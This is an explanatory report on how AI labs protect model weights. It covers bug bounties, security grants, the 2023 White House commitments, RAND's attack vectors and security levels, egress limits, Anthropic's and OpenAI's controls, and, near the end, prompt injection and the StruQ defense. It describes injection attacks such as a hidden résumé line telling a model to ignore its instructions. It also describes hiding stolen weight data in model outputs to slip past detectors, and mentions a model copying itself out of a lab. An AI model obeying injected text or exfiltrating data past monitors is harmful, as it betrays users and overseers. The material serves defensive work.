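# Cybersecurity grants and bug bounties at AI labs, and what they do to protect model weights

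## Model weights, bug bounties and security grants: the basic ideas

AI companies pay outsiders to improve security in two main ways. A bug bounty is a standing offer of money to people who report a flaw that falls within published rules. A security grant pays a researcher or an organization in advance to build or study a defense. In July 2023, seven leading AI companies promised the White House that they would protect the weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model) of their unreleased models and reward outsiders for reporting flaws. A company can do a lot to keep one of these promises while doing very little to keep the other.

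### What weights are, and what a thief gets

A large language model runs a very long series of multiplications and additions. It takes in text as numbers, transforms those numbers in layer after layer, and predicts the next piece of text. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. They start out random, and training repeatedly adjusts each one to make the predictions a little better. The program that does the multiplying is short, and much of its design is public knowledge. Most of what the company paid for in training is in the weights. A law firm's summary, WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023), describes a weight as the "mathematical instructions that allow AI models to function", which conveys the importance of weights but is slightly off, because the instructions are the program. The White House called weights "the most essential part of an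 AI system" in a fact sheet preserved by AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

Training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of computing, but copying its weights takes almost none, so a thief can get the trained model without paying for the training. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. That fits on an ordinary hard drive and can be sent over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in about four and a half hours.

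Someone who steals a model's weights also gets the model without most of its safeguards. Account checks, usage logs and the filters that screen questions and answers run on the company's servers and are not part of the stolen file. The model's trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests is in the weights, but whoever holds them can erode it with some further training.

A company can change a stolen password, but it can't recover or disable stolen weights. The copy keeps working because it never needs to contact the company's servers, and it can be duplicated perfectly. A court can order a known thief to delete the file, but that is not much use against a foreign intelligence service. Two things limit the damage: running a frontier model takes a lot of expensive chips, and the copy falls behind as newer models appear.

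Misuse through a product is a different problem from theft of the weights, because the model still runs on the company's machines. Someone who talks a chatbot past its safety rules (a jailbreak) may do serious harm, but the company can read the logs, close the account and tighten the filter for every user at once.

A rival can also train its own model to imitate another model's answers, which engineers call distillation. It sends a great many questions through ordinary accounts and trains on the answers it collects. This produces new weights, usually for a model that comes close to the original on some tasks and falls short on others. The rival doesn't break into a server, though it probably violates the terms of service, and the defense is to watch for suspicious patterns of use.

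In model extraction, someone works out a model's actual weights or structure from its answers. This is hard to classify because the attack looks like ordinary use but the result resembles theft. In a table of criteria for AI bug reports, Google accepted attacks that extract the exact architecture or weights of a confidential model, and excluded those that do not recover them precisely. It also excluded jailbreaks in a user's own session and directed those to a separate channel.

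### One bug report, from discovery to publication

Suppose a researcher finds that a storage server at an AI company sends out files without asking for a password. Before going further, the researcher reads the company's rules. These set the scope, meaning the systems and kinds of flaw that the company accepts or excludes. They usually also contain a safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. The promise matters because testing someone else's server without permission can be a crime. However, it binds only the company, not prosecutors or a cloud provider whose machines the researcher also touched. The rules normally tell researchers to stop as soon as they have proof of a flaw, so this one downloads only a single harmless file.

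The researcher then submits the report through a form, often on a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd that runs bounties for many companies. These forms vary widely in length. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, including those of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and consulted 49 experts. OpenAI's form on Bugcrowd has 7 fields, while the form of MITRE ATLAS, which catalogs attacks on AI systems, has 53. Longer forms bring in fewer reports but let the recipient act on them faster.

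The next step is triage, which means checking reports, discarding invalid ones and ranking the rest by severity. Someone at the platform or the company repeats the researcher's steps, confirms that the server is in scope and looks for an earlier report of the same flaw. Duplicates usually earn nothing, and Google's criteria excluded any issue the company already knew about. These checks are quick for an open server. A flaw in a model's behavior is harder to check, because the same model reaches users in several versions and through several products. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, version, access channel and user's location. Most of the forms ask only for the model's name, or leave the other details to a free-text box.

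The severity rating often follows the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a public formula that gives a score from 0 to 10 based on how hard the attack is, what access the attacker needs beforehand and how much damage a successful attack would do. The rating depends heavily on context. It is low if the open server holds old marketing pictures, but the same mistake is an emergency if the server holds login keys for the machines where the weights are stored.

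Engineers then fix the server, and the researcher may check that the fix works. The company pays more for more severe flaws. Some programs pay as soon as the company confirms the flaw during triage, while others pay only after the fix.

The last step is publication. The researcher usually agrees to keep quiet until the fix is out and may then describe the flaw, but some companies forbid publication without their consent. Of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues compared, nine allow public disclosure and only three let the reporter stay anonymous. When a flaw affects several companies' models, the researcher generally has to repeat the process with each company, since companies do not pass reports on by default.

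### Disclosure policies, bounties and hired tests

A vulnerability disclosure policy is a set of published rules for reporting flaws, which need not offer payment. A bug bounty is roughly such a policy with published payment rates. Many companies have both. The policy gives people who find flaws a lawful way to report them, and the bounty adds a financial incentive to look for them.

Bug bounties can be public, open to anyone, or private, open only to researchers the company invites. A private program attracts fewer worthless reports and lets the company show testers things it would not make public, but fewer people look for bugs. An earlier version of an Anthropic transparency page listed a publicly accessible disclosure policy and "private bug bounty programs" on HackerOne. Anyone could therefore report a flaw, but people who had not been invited had no standing offer of payment. The July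 2026 version no longer calls the bounties private. It lists them alongside the disclosure policy and an email address for jailbreaks and other safety concerns.

In a hired security test, a company contracts with testers it has chosen, agrees with them on what they will attack, and pays for their time whether or not they find anything. Anthropic also lists this separately, as independent assessors who evaluate its security measures. For protecting weights, the most useful feature of a hired test is that testers can start with an employee's laptop and a working login, and find out how far a dishonest employee would get. Bounty hunters normally start where any stranger would, with a public website or an ordinary customer account, and no company is likely to offer the general public an employee's access.

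### How a grant differs

A bounty pays only for results, so a researcher who searches for a month and finds nothing earns nothing. With a grant, the funder takes on that risk by paying for work before it is done. Grants typically fund defenses that anyone can use, such as a tool that finds bugs in open-source code, rather than the search for flaws in the funder's own systems. Support can also take the form of free access to a model. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave its launch partners, and then more than 40 other organizations, access to its model Mythos Preview for defensive work.

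Grants don't usually involve examining the funder's own servers, so any benefit to the funder's weights is indirect. AI companies use much of the same open-source software as everyone else, and a fix to that software protects them too if they install it.

### The promises of July 2023

The seven companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The official text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight numbered commitments. Its security section consists of the two that are relevant here.

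Commitment 3 is to invest in "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" for a company's "proprietary and unreleased model weights". Signatories agree to treat these weights as core intellectual property. They must limit access to people whose jobs require it and set up a robust program for detecting insider threats, consistent with how they protect their most valuable trade secrets. They must also store and work with the weights in "an appropriately secure environment". The text doesn't specify how secure that is, but the research organization RAND later provided a scale of security levels from SL1 to SL5.

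Commitment 4, "Incent third-party discovery and reporting of issues and vulnerabilities", is based on the premise that AI systems may still have weaknesses after robust red-teaming (deliberate attacks by testers, covered in commitment 1). Companies agree to set up "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" for the responsible disclosure of weaknesses, or to include AI systems in their existing bug bounties. The text's only example of a weakness is "unsafe behaviors", so a company that pays only for jailbreaks would seem to satisfy the wording in full without learning anything about the security of its servers.

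Commitments 3 and 4 don't mention each other, and neither mentions grants. The closest provision is commitment 8, on society's greatest challenges, in which companies agree to support the development of AI that can help with problems including "combating cyber threats". A company could therefore fund defensive research generously without doing anything to meet commitment 3 or 4.

The July promise also covered fewer models than it first appears to. Where the text mentions particular models, it applies only to those more powerful overall than the industry frontier of the time, which it describes as including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Read literally, the promise did not cover the weights of GPT-4 itself. Eight more companies signed in September, on terms set out in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), and Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments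 to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the September version changed the threshold to each company's own most advanced model. That made more sense for companies not at the frontier.

### Where the promises stand now

The commitments were voluntary, and the White House attached no penalty for breaking them. A broken public promise still carries some legal risk, because the Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies for deceiving the public. No one set up a way to monitor what the companies did, which Wang and colleagues regard as the main flaw in the design. They therefore had to score companies on public disclosures alone, and the average score for weight security was 17%.

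President Trump rescinded the Biden administration's executive order on AI in January 2025, but Wang and colleagues point out that the companies' promises "were not undone". Early that year Anthropic removed several of its promises from its website, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*. Its co-founder Jack Clark then said the company still intended to honor them, as reported in People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025).

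The companies also intended their 2023 promises to last only until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force. For weights, that may have happened. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, took effect at the start of 2026, and the state's attorney general enforces its civil penalties, as Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) explains. Large developers must now publish a safety framework that describes how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorized modification or transfer "by internal or external parties", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Anthropic already presents its protection of weights under the framework it wrote to comply with SB 53.

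A company could argue on this basis that commitment 3 has lapsed. The argument has some force because SB 53 covers both insiders and outsiders and carries penalties. But SB 53 is only one state's law, and it lets developers choose which practices to describe, whereas commitment 3 named restricted access, insider detection and a secure environment. The argument does not apply to commitment 4, because SB 53 does not require anyone to run a bounty.

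On September 29, 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed a newer federal agreement with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and a committee of the board. None of the four, as described there, deals specifically with model weights or bug bounties. An auditor might well look at both, but the White House announced no means of enforcement, and Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

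The promise to reward outsiders is therefore voluntary, while the promise to guard weights is partly a matter of state law, and there is no formal link between them. A bounty can still help protect weights in practice. The researcher who reported the open storage server was working under a bounty, and that report protected the weights if the server held keys that gave access to them, whereas a jailbreak report under the same bounty would not have. Whether a particular program helps a company guard its weights depends on which systems it opens to testing, which findings it pays for, and whether a thief would try to reach the weights through those systems.

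## How labs guard model weights against theft

Attackers can reach a model's weights by many routes, few of which start at the public websites and customer accounts that bounty hunters usually test. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists 38 of these routes, divides attackers into five classes by their money, skill and access, and describes the security a lab would need against each class, on a scale from SL1 to SL5. The scale is rough, but readers can use it to judge which attackers a given bounty or grant would hinder.

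### Thirty-eight routes to the weights

RAND calls a route to stealing weights an attack vector. Its researchers built their list of vectors from published cases and interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them staff at frontier AI companies. They included a vector if they found a real attack that had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for cases that remain secret. The vectors fall into nine categories.

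| Category | Vectors | A plain example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | A hacker exploits a known flaw in a program that an employee hasn't updated |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | An employee types a password into a fake login page |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | A bug in the login software lets a stranger in without a password |
| Bypassing the security system altogether | 3 | An engineer leaves a spare copy of the weights on a poorly protected server |
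| AI-specific attacks | 5 | A specially written prompt makes the model's server run the attacker's code |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | A spy reconstructs data from a computer's radio emissions |
| Unauthorized physical access | 7 | An intruder plugs a device into a machine in the data center |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | A criminal hides malicious code in a library that the lab installs |
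| Human intelligence | 5 | A foreign agency bribes or blackmails an engineer |

These attacks range from cheap ones to a military takeover of the building. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. The breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer, more than two years after a patch for the flaw came out. A bug bounty on the company's servers would presumably have missed it, since employees' personal computers are not normally in scope.

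The AI-specific category includes distillation and model extraction, because RAND was concerned about attackers imitating a model as well as copying it. The experts agreed that they were very unsure how well these attacks work. They disagreed about spies and physical break-ins but mostly agreed about ordinary hacking. RAND suspects the whole list understates the threat, because most operations by well-resourced states never become public.

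Strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another. A lab can encrypt its main store of weights and still lose them through a forgotten copy on a test machine. An outside bounty hunter can look for flaws in the first four categories and in parts of a few others, but can't find out whether an engineer would take a bribe.

### Five classes of attacker and five levels of security

Each security level corresponds to one class of attacker. RAND defines the classes by what a single operation could draw on.

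| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have far less money but much more access |
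| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND asked its experts to score each attack vector from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high feasibility) for each class of attacker, assuming the victim was an average technology company with SL1 security. RAND then placed the defense against each vector at the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1. Eight vectors scored 1 for the three weaker classes and higher for states, so a lab that plans only for criminals and insiders could leave those eight undefended.

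RAND's security levels do not cover insiders until SL3, though RAND warns that they are "one of the biggest risks" for a system at SL2. SL3 requires a program to detect insiders, SL4 adds occasional tests of employees' integrity, and at SL5 nobody works near the weights unsupervised. RAND groups insiders with crime syndicates because a robust defense against either costs about the same, although the defenses only partly overlap.

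RAND lists bug bounties among several dozen measures at SL2, a level that by definition leaves out insiders. Of the two White House promises of 2023, rewards for outsiders are an SL2 measure, and a program against insider threats is an SL3 measure.

The levels rest on expert judgment. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously slow a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND says its lists are meant to inform security teams and are not a complete standard or a compliance regime. A lab that says it has reached SL3 is therefore giving its own assessment unless it names someone else who checked.

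### The main controls

A lab first has to know where its weights are. Researchers copy models to run experiments, and every copy is another target. At SL2, RAND expects a lab to keep weights only on servers, never on laptops, and to monitor copies across its network. At SL3, it expects the lab to move the weights into central stores on machines used for nothing else.

RAND's experts disagreed more about how many people should have access. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Part of the disagreement disappears if people can use the weights without being able to copy them. Most researchers need to run or adjust a model but don't need to open the file itself. At SL3, therefore, a lab places a narrow software interface between people and the weights. The interface accepts a request, such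 as running a prompt, and returns only the result.

Two-person approval covers employees who still need direct access to the weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a process in which the employee logs in with a physical security key, gives a reason for the request, and waits for a second person to approve it. The permission then expires automatically. A thief with one stolen login also has to fool or recruit a second person. The control is weaker against two employees who work together, or one whose job gives them a believable reason for access.

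Ordinary encryption protects weights on a disk or in transit between machines, but a chip must decrypt them before it can use them. At that point, anyone who controls the computer's operating system can usually read them from memory. Confidential computing reduces this risk. The processor sets aside memory that the rest of the machine cannot read and proves to a separate key server which program it is running. The server releases the decryption key only if that program is approved. RAND includes this at SL4, and its experts overwhelmingly supported it as the next step, though in mid-2024 they did not consider it ready for production. One of OpenAI's cybersecurity grants funded work on secure enclaves of this kind.

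All of these controls depend partly on software, which an attacker may take over. From SL4 upward, RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points, and wants specialized hardware on every external interface to the weights. At SL5, weights that are not in production use sit on a network with no connection to the outside world. RAND also asks for two independent layers of defense at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because a state may hold several zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) and use them together.

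Labs also need people to test the defenses as a whole by attacking them. RAND recommends outside reviews and bounties starting at SL2. At SL3, it calls for an elite external team with substantial funding, access to the designs and code, and instructions to test what an insider could do. At SL4, both the testers and automated tools try to extract the weights.

### Egress limits

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a protected system in a given time. It still works after the other controls have failed. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, nobody can have stolen more than that, whatever method they used.

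The time needed to steal a file is its size divided by the transfer rate. At 100 megabytes a second, one terabyte (a million megabytes) takes about 2.8 hours to transfer, so a thief could finish overnight. At 1 megabyte a second, it takes about 11.6 days, which gives the security team a fair chance to notice.

A cap on outgoing data works only if the model is much larger than the data that has to leave for legitimate reasons, and a popular service sends out a lot of text. Suppose 100,000 people are receiving answers at once, each at 50 tokens a second (a token is a word or piece of a word, about four bytes of text). The service then sends 20 megabytes a second, and the cap can't be lower than that. A thief who took over the whole allowance could remove a terabyte in about 14 hours, but every customer would lose service and someone would notice. A patient thief might take only 5 percent of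 it, or 1 megabyte a second, and finish in the same 11.6 days. A busy service therefore needs both a cap and monitoring that can spot a 5 percent discrepancy.

Compressing chatbot text can help a lab slow the theft of its weights. Rinberg and colleagues used a language model to compress such text to roughly a tenth of its size. In the example above, that would let the lab lower its cap to 2 megabytes a second, and a thief who used all of that capacity would need almost six days to steal the weights. A thief can also compress the weights somewhat to shorten the theft, though weights generally compress less well than text. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) still describes strict upload limits as among the most straightforward and effective defenses.

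Rinberg and colleagues also tried a far more extreme version. A small model attempts a problem and asks ten yes-or-no questions about its own solution. A large model answers them, and the small model revises its work. Only ten bits have to leave the large model's servers. In tests with Anthropic's Claude Haiku as the small model and Claude Opus as the large one, the small model solved between 23 and 72 percent of the problems that only the large model had solved before on easier benchmarks, and between 7 and 38 percent on harder ones. The method is still far from replacing a normal chatbot. These figures overstate its performance because the large model had the correct answer when it replied, and on the easier benchmarks, most of the gain also appeared when the small model answered its own questions.

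RAND's experts had a heated debate about limits on how much data a system can send out. Some called the limits an incredibly useful way to prevent theft that would barely affect legitimate use, while others thought they would be ineffective and very damaging to legitimate use. Both could be right about different systems, because a research cluster that sends out little besides test results can work under a very low cap, whereas a server for millions of customers cannot.

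Even with a tight cap, a thief who controls the server can nudge the model's choice of words to hide data in its answers, which an accomplice with an ordinary account can then collect. One countermeasure is to recompute the answers and check that the model would have produced them. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) also recommends blocking any outgoing message that doesn't match an incoming request, so that a thief who controls the server can't send data unprompted.

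*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) tested a check of this kind on four models. The check quickly caught attackers who did not know the random seed that determines the model's word choices. Some attackers who knew the seed and hid only a few hundredths of a bit in each token went undetected for 250 responses. At 0.03 bits per token, the busy service in the example would take about 20 months to leak a terabyte, even if every answer carried stolen data. But a 256-bit encryption key would fit into about 8,500 tokens, or a few long answers. The check can therefore make bulk theft impractically slow but still miss the theft of a key that unlocks a copy of the weights stored elsewhere.

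An egress limit also covers only the network, so it does not stop someone from walking out with a hard drive. This is why RAND pairs its hardware limits at SL4 with a ban on devices near the machines that store weights.

### The SL5 draft standard

In 2024 RAND wrote that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, is trying to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. Version 0.1 of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a preliminary draft dated March 2026 that appeared online in May. The contributors named in the acknowledgments include Anthropic's deputy security chief, OpenAI's security chief and a former security chief of Google DeepMind, but this does not imply that they endorse the draft or that their companies will follow it.

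The draft concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. It is meant to let a lab switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. The draft is written as a set of additions to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's main catalog of security controls.

The design's outer zone is a network with no internet connection, where researchers work and AI models run experiments. Inside it are weight enclaves, which hold the protected models and the systems that need direct access to them, such as those that train or run them. Each enclave occupies a single building and runs only software that the lab has tested, approved and cryptographically signed. No network cable may directly link two enclaves.

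Hardware at the enclave's edge physically limits how much data can flow out, so the limit holds even if an attacker controls all the software and nobody detects the theft. The lab sets the limit according to the size of the model and the attackers it expects. Larger transfers have to leave on encrypted physical media under guard. To stay under the limit, a lab can put systems that use a lot of data inside the enclave, or remove a model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave. Thiergart and colleagues state that this approach assumes the models are substantially larger than the outputs that must leave the enclave. If they aren't, the lab needs other controls.

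The draft covers training, research and a company's internal use of its models. It prohibits outside network connections, so a lab could not serve the public from a network that follows it. RAND's version of SL5 made an exception for production use. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a lab close to automating its own AI research, where the most valuable models may be used mainly inside the company. The weights would lose much of this protection if the lab also put them on an ordinary customer-facing server.

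Several parts of the design may not work yet. Training one model across several sites requires transferring huge amounts of data between them, which the rule on physical media could prevent. Thiergart and colleagues are also unsure whether a private company can vet staff well enough without government help. Current chips fall short too. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory protection depends partly on a separate processor, and commercial chipmakers generally do not promise that their chips will resist physical attacks. Closing such gaps takes years, so labs would have to press chipmakers for fixes early in chip design.

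### Why ideas are harder to guard than files

A lab also has secrets that are not in the weights. In July 2026 RAND extended its framework to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), which drew on a workshop with 20 experts, lists 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories. Most are carried over from the 2024 list, but six are new, including casual conversation that draws out secrets, former employees, and someone reading a screen over a researcher's shoulder.

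Almost every control described so far relies on weights being a single, very large file. A lab can put the file in one place, count the copies and slow its exit. But an important idea may fit into a few sentences. At 1 megabyte a second, a one-page description can leave in a few thousandths of a second, so an egress limit offers no protection. The idea also exists in code, design documents, chat messages and the heads of everyone who works with it. Workshop participants thought that an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

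Someone who steals weights has a working model that same day. A stolen training method can't be run by itself, but the thief can use it in every model they build from then on if they have the chips, data and engineers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to make a model more helpful. A rival who had stolen this technique before it was published would have gained an advantage in each later generation of models.

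The main defense is compartmentalization, which means dividing knowledge so that few people have the complete picture. It starts at the second of five insight security levels as an informal habit of telling only those who need to know. At the third it becomes a formal system of labels and access lists, and at the fourth encryption separates the compartments. At the fifth, nobody may belong to more than one top compartment, staff may not work remotely on protected ideas, and they may have to live on site. The experts largely agreed that such rules would be burdensome but disagreed about whether protecting the ideas justified them. A lab may reasonably choose a high level for its weights and a lower one for its ideas.

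Bounties help somewhat, because exposed passwords and misconfigured servers were among the routes the experts considered feasible even for amateurs. But the experts worried most about people, and bounty reports can't stop an employee from revealing secrets. The White House promise to guard unreleased weights also did not cover ideas.

### What the labs say they do

Anthropic has described its defenses in unusual detail. It activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections as a precaution when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It could not rule out that the model might significantly help someone with basic scientific training make or obtain biological or similar weapons. ASL-3 consists of a deployment standard, which covers misuse through the product, and a security standard, which covers theft of the weights. The security standard's goal is for Anthropic to be "highly protected against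 most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

Anthropic's standard covers most attackers: politically motivated hackers, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, some employees, and state-sponsored programs that use broad, untargeted methods. It leaves out state programs that specifically target Anthropic and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources that could build new attacks from zero-days. Anthropic justified leaving them out by saying it expected further testing to confirm that the model would not add much to what these groups can already do. That reasoning is about weapons, so it has little bearing on a state that wants the weights for commercial or military advantage.

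Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excluded more insiders than its wording suggests. Anthropic promised controls against "basic" insiders, meaning people with neither permanent nor temporary access to the systems that process weights. It classed anyone who had permanent access, or who could request temporary access, as a "sophisticated" insider, regardless of skill. These people were out of scope, as were insiders working for a state. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders as senior as a member of the research team, so on paper ASL-3 required less protection against insiders than SL3. Anthropic's two-person approval does restrain people with access, so its practice may have been better than its stated target.

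To meet the standard, Anthropic added more than 100 controls. These included two-person approval, software that blocks unapproved programs on employees' computers, and extra review of changes to sensitive code. The company had 5.2 percent of its staff working on security and related tasks, near the low end of the 5 to 10 percent it had planned for.

Anthropic called its egress limits "preliminary" and expected them to become tight enough "over time" to make undetected theft very difficult, which implies that they were not that tight in May 2025. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* describes Anthropic as using egress limits as a strong guarantee, a stronger claim than Anthropic itself made. To set any limit, Anthropic had to find out how data was leaving its systems, and it reports that this work had already improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks.

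Anthropic also listed a bug bounty and penetration testing (hired attacks on its systems) among the ways it audits its security standard. It wrote that the outside experts involved look for weaknesses in its infrastructure and product that could compromise the protection of weights. This links a bounty directly to weights, which the White House promises did not do. A separate bounty for jailbreaks falls under the deployment standard.

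The list of excluded attackers comes from version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary framework that contains the ASL levels. Anthropic has since replaced that version several times, and says version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists weight security among the measures that limit what its own models could do during internal use. The SL5 draft likewise treats a model that tries to copy itself out of the lab as a kind of insider.

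OpenAI and Google have published less about how their security controls work. In a June 2024 account of its research infrastructure, OpenAI said that access to stored research weights required approval from several people, and that data could leave the research environment only for approved destinations. This restriction doesn't limit how much data leaves, so by itself it would not slow a thief who had taken over an approved destination. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required stronger security for models that OpenAI rated High or Critical in dangerous capabilities.

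The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework used RAND's scale to recommend protection in line with SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, and higher levels for models that could greatly speed up or automate AI research. These recommendations described what a lab should have in place once a model reaches a certain capability, not what Google had already built.

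All three companies have stated targets or described controls, but none has shown that a thief would fail. Anthropic offered the most outside evidence. It holds several security certifications, including ISO 27001, and outside auditors examined the initial design of its ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements. Such certifications show that a company manages security in an orderly way, and a design review comes before any test of whether the finished controls work. Anthropic also reported simulated attacks by its own and outside testers, but it did not publish how far they got. To verify that a company has reached a given security level, a capable outside team would have to start with an employee's access, try to take the weights, and fail.

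## OpenAI's Cybersecurity Grant Program

OpenAI opened its Cybersecurity Grant Program in June 2023, a month before the White House promises. It offered $1 million to outsiders who wanted to use AI to defend computer systems. Protecting OpenAI's own weights was never its main purpose. Of the first eight projects the company described, only one could protect weights directly, by running models inside secure enclaves. Most of the others could help only by making ordinary software and servers harder to attack.

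### The awards and the terms

In its launch announcement, OpenAI said it wanted to get AI tools to defenders first, measure how well AI models do security work, and improve public discussion of the subject. It offered grants in increments of $10,000, as cash, API credits (prepaid access to OpenAI's models) or an equivalent. People could apply at any time. OpenAI strongly preferred practical tools and methods, would not fund offensive security projects, and wanted recipients to share their results "for maximal public benefit".

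The announcement suggested 16 topics, such as patching flaws automatically, setting traps for attackers and moving old code into safer programming languages. Only one, confidential computing on GPUs (the chips that run most large AI models), relates specifically to weights.

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Grant Program terms* (2023) let recipients spend a grant only on the approved project. Recipients can't sell or transfer credits, or exchange them for cash. Applicants must disclose earlier research and ongoing projects related to the proposal, including any university program or other funder behind it. They keep the intellectual property in their proposals, but OpenAI may use their names and project descriptions in its publicity. OpenAI also tells applicants not to send anything confidential because it expects the research to become public.

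The terms don't set a date for publishing results, require a report to OpenAI, or give recipients access to OpenAI's servers. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Grant Program application* says that the company may develop or fund a project identical to one an applicant submits. A company with many security projects of its own would want that protection, but the clause gives a startup some reason not to submit its best idea.

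### How many projects, and how much money

OpenAI's *Empowering defenders through our Cybersecurity Grant Program* (2024) reports that the program had received more than 600 applications by June 2024. By March 2025, according to *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025), OpenAI had reviewed over a thousand applications and funded 28, which is less than 3 percent.

If OpenAI had spent the whole $1 million on those 28 projects, the average award would have been about $36,000, but OpenAI did not disclose its actual spending in either update. Twenty-eight awards of $10,000 each would have cost only $280,000, and OpenAI could also have added money to the fund. Credits presumably cost OpenAI less than their face value. At least one recipient, the Canadian startup CoGuard, declined to say how much it had received, according to BetaKit's *CoGuard received funding from OpenAI’s Cybersecurity Grant Program*.

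In July 2026, the application form mentioned "thousands of applications in previous rounds" but gave no newer count of awards, so the success rate since March 2025 is unknown.

### The eight projects OpenAI described

OpenAI said its June 2024 update covered "a few" of the projects it had supported. The projects in the update varied widely in how much they could help protect model weights.

| Recipient | Work | Could it protect weights? |
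|---|---|---|
| Mithril Security | Running models in secure enclaves | Directly, if a lab kept its own weights in the enclave |
| CoGuard | Finding and correcting badly configured software | Indirectly, by closing common ways into servers |
| Boston University | Improving language models' ability to find and fix flaws in code | Indirectly, if a lab fixed its own code this way |
| UC Santa Cruz | AI agents that respond to network intruders | Indirectly, by stopping an intruder on the way to the weights |
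| MIT | Automating red-teaming and hacking contests | Indirectly, by testing defenses |
| David Wagner's lab, UC Berkeley | Defending models against prompt injection | Indirectly, where AI agents can reach weights or keys |
| Adam Breuer's lab, Dartmouth | Protecting private training data | No |
| Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro | Training and free tools for students, journalists and investigators | No |

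The MIT project shows how hard it is to exclude offensive work. A system that can plan and carry out attacks in a contest could also be useful against a real target, so OpenAI must have interpreted its exclusion fairly narrowly.

CoGuard's project is closer to everyday security. The company used OpenAI's models to write and update rules for configuring software. Such rules might have caught the open storage server in the earlier example. OpenAI accepted the project in December 2023 and paid in February 2024. CoGuard's co-founder Albert Heinle told BetaKit that the test was successful, but the article gives no measurements.

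### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in material that a model will read. A job applicant might add a line in tiny print telling the model to ignore its instructions and give the résumé a score of 10. The attack works because the developer's instructions and the outside data reach the model as one stream of text. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) compares this to an old trick on the telephone network, which carried its control signals on the same line as callers' voices. People made free calls using a toy whistle from a cereal box that produced the right tone.

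StruQ, from Wagner's lab, separates the instruction from the data in software and trains the model to follow only the marked instruction. A program in front of the model marks each part with reserved symbols and deletes any such symbols that appear in the data, so that an attacker can't fake a boundary. The researchers fine-tuned the model on a mixture of ordinary examples and examples with a stray instruction in the data, which the correct answer ignored.

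Chen and colleagues tested StruQ on two small open models, Llama-7B and Mistral-7B. One of the best handwritten attacks faked a completed answer and then gave a new instruction. It succeeded 96 percent of the time against each undefended model, but never against the models with StruQ. No other handwritten attack worked more than 2 percent of the time against StruQ. The models stayed about as useful as before.

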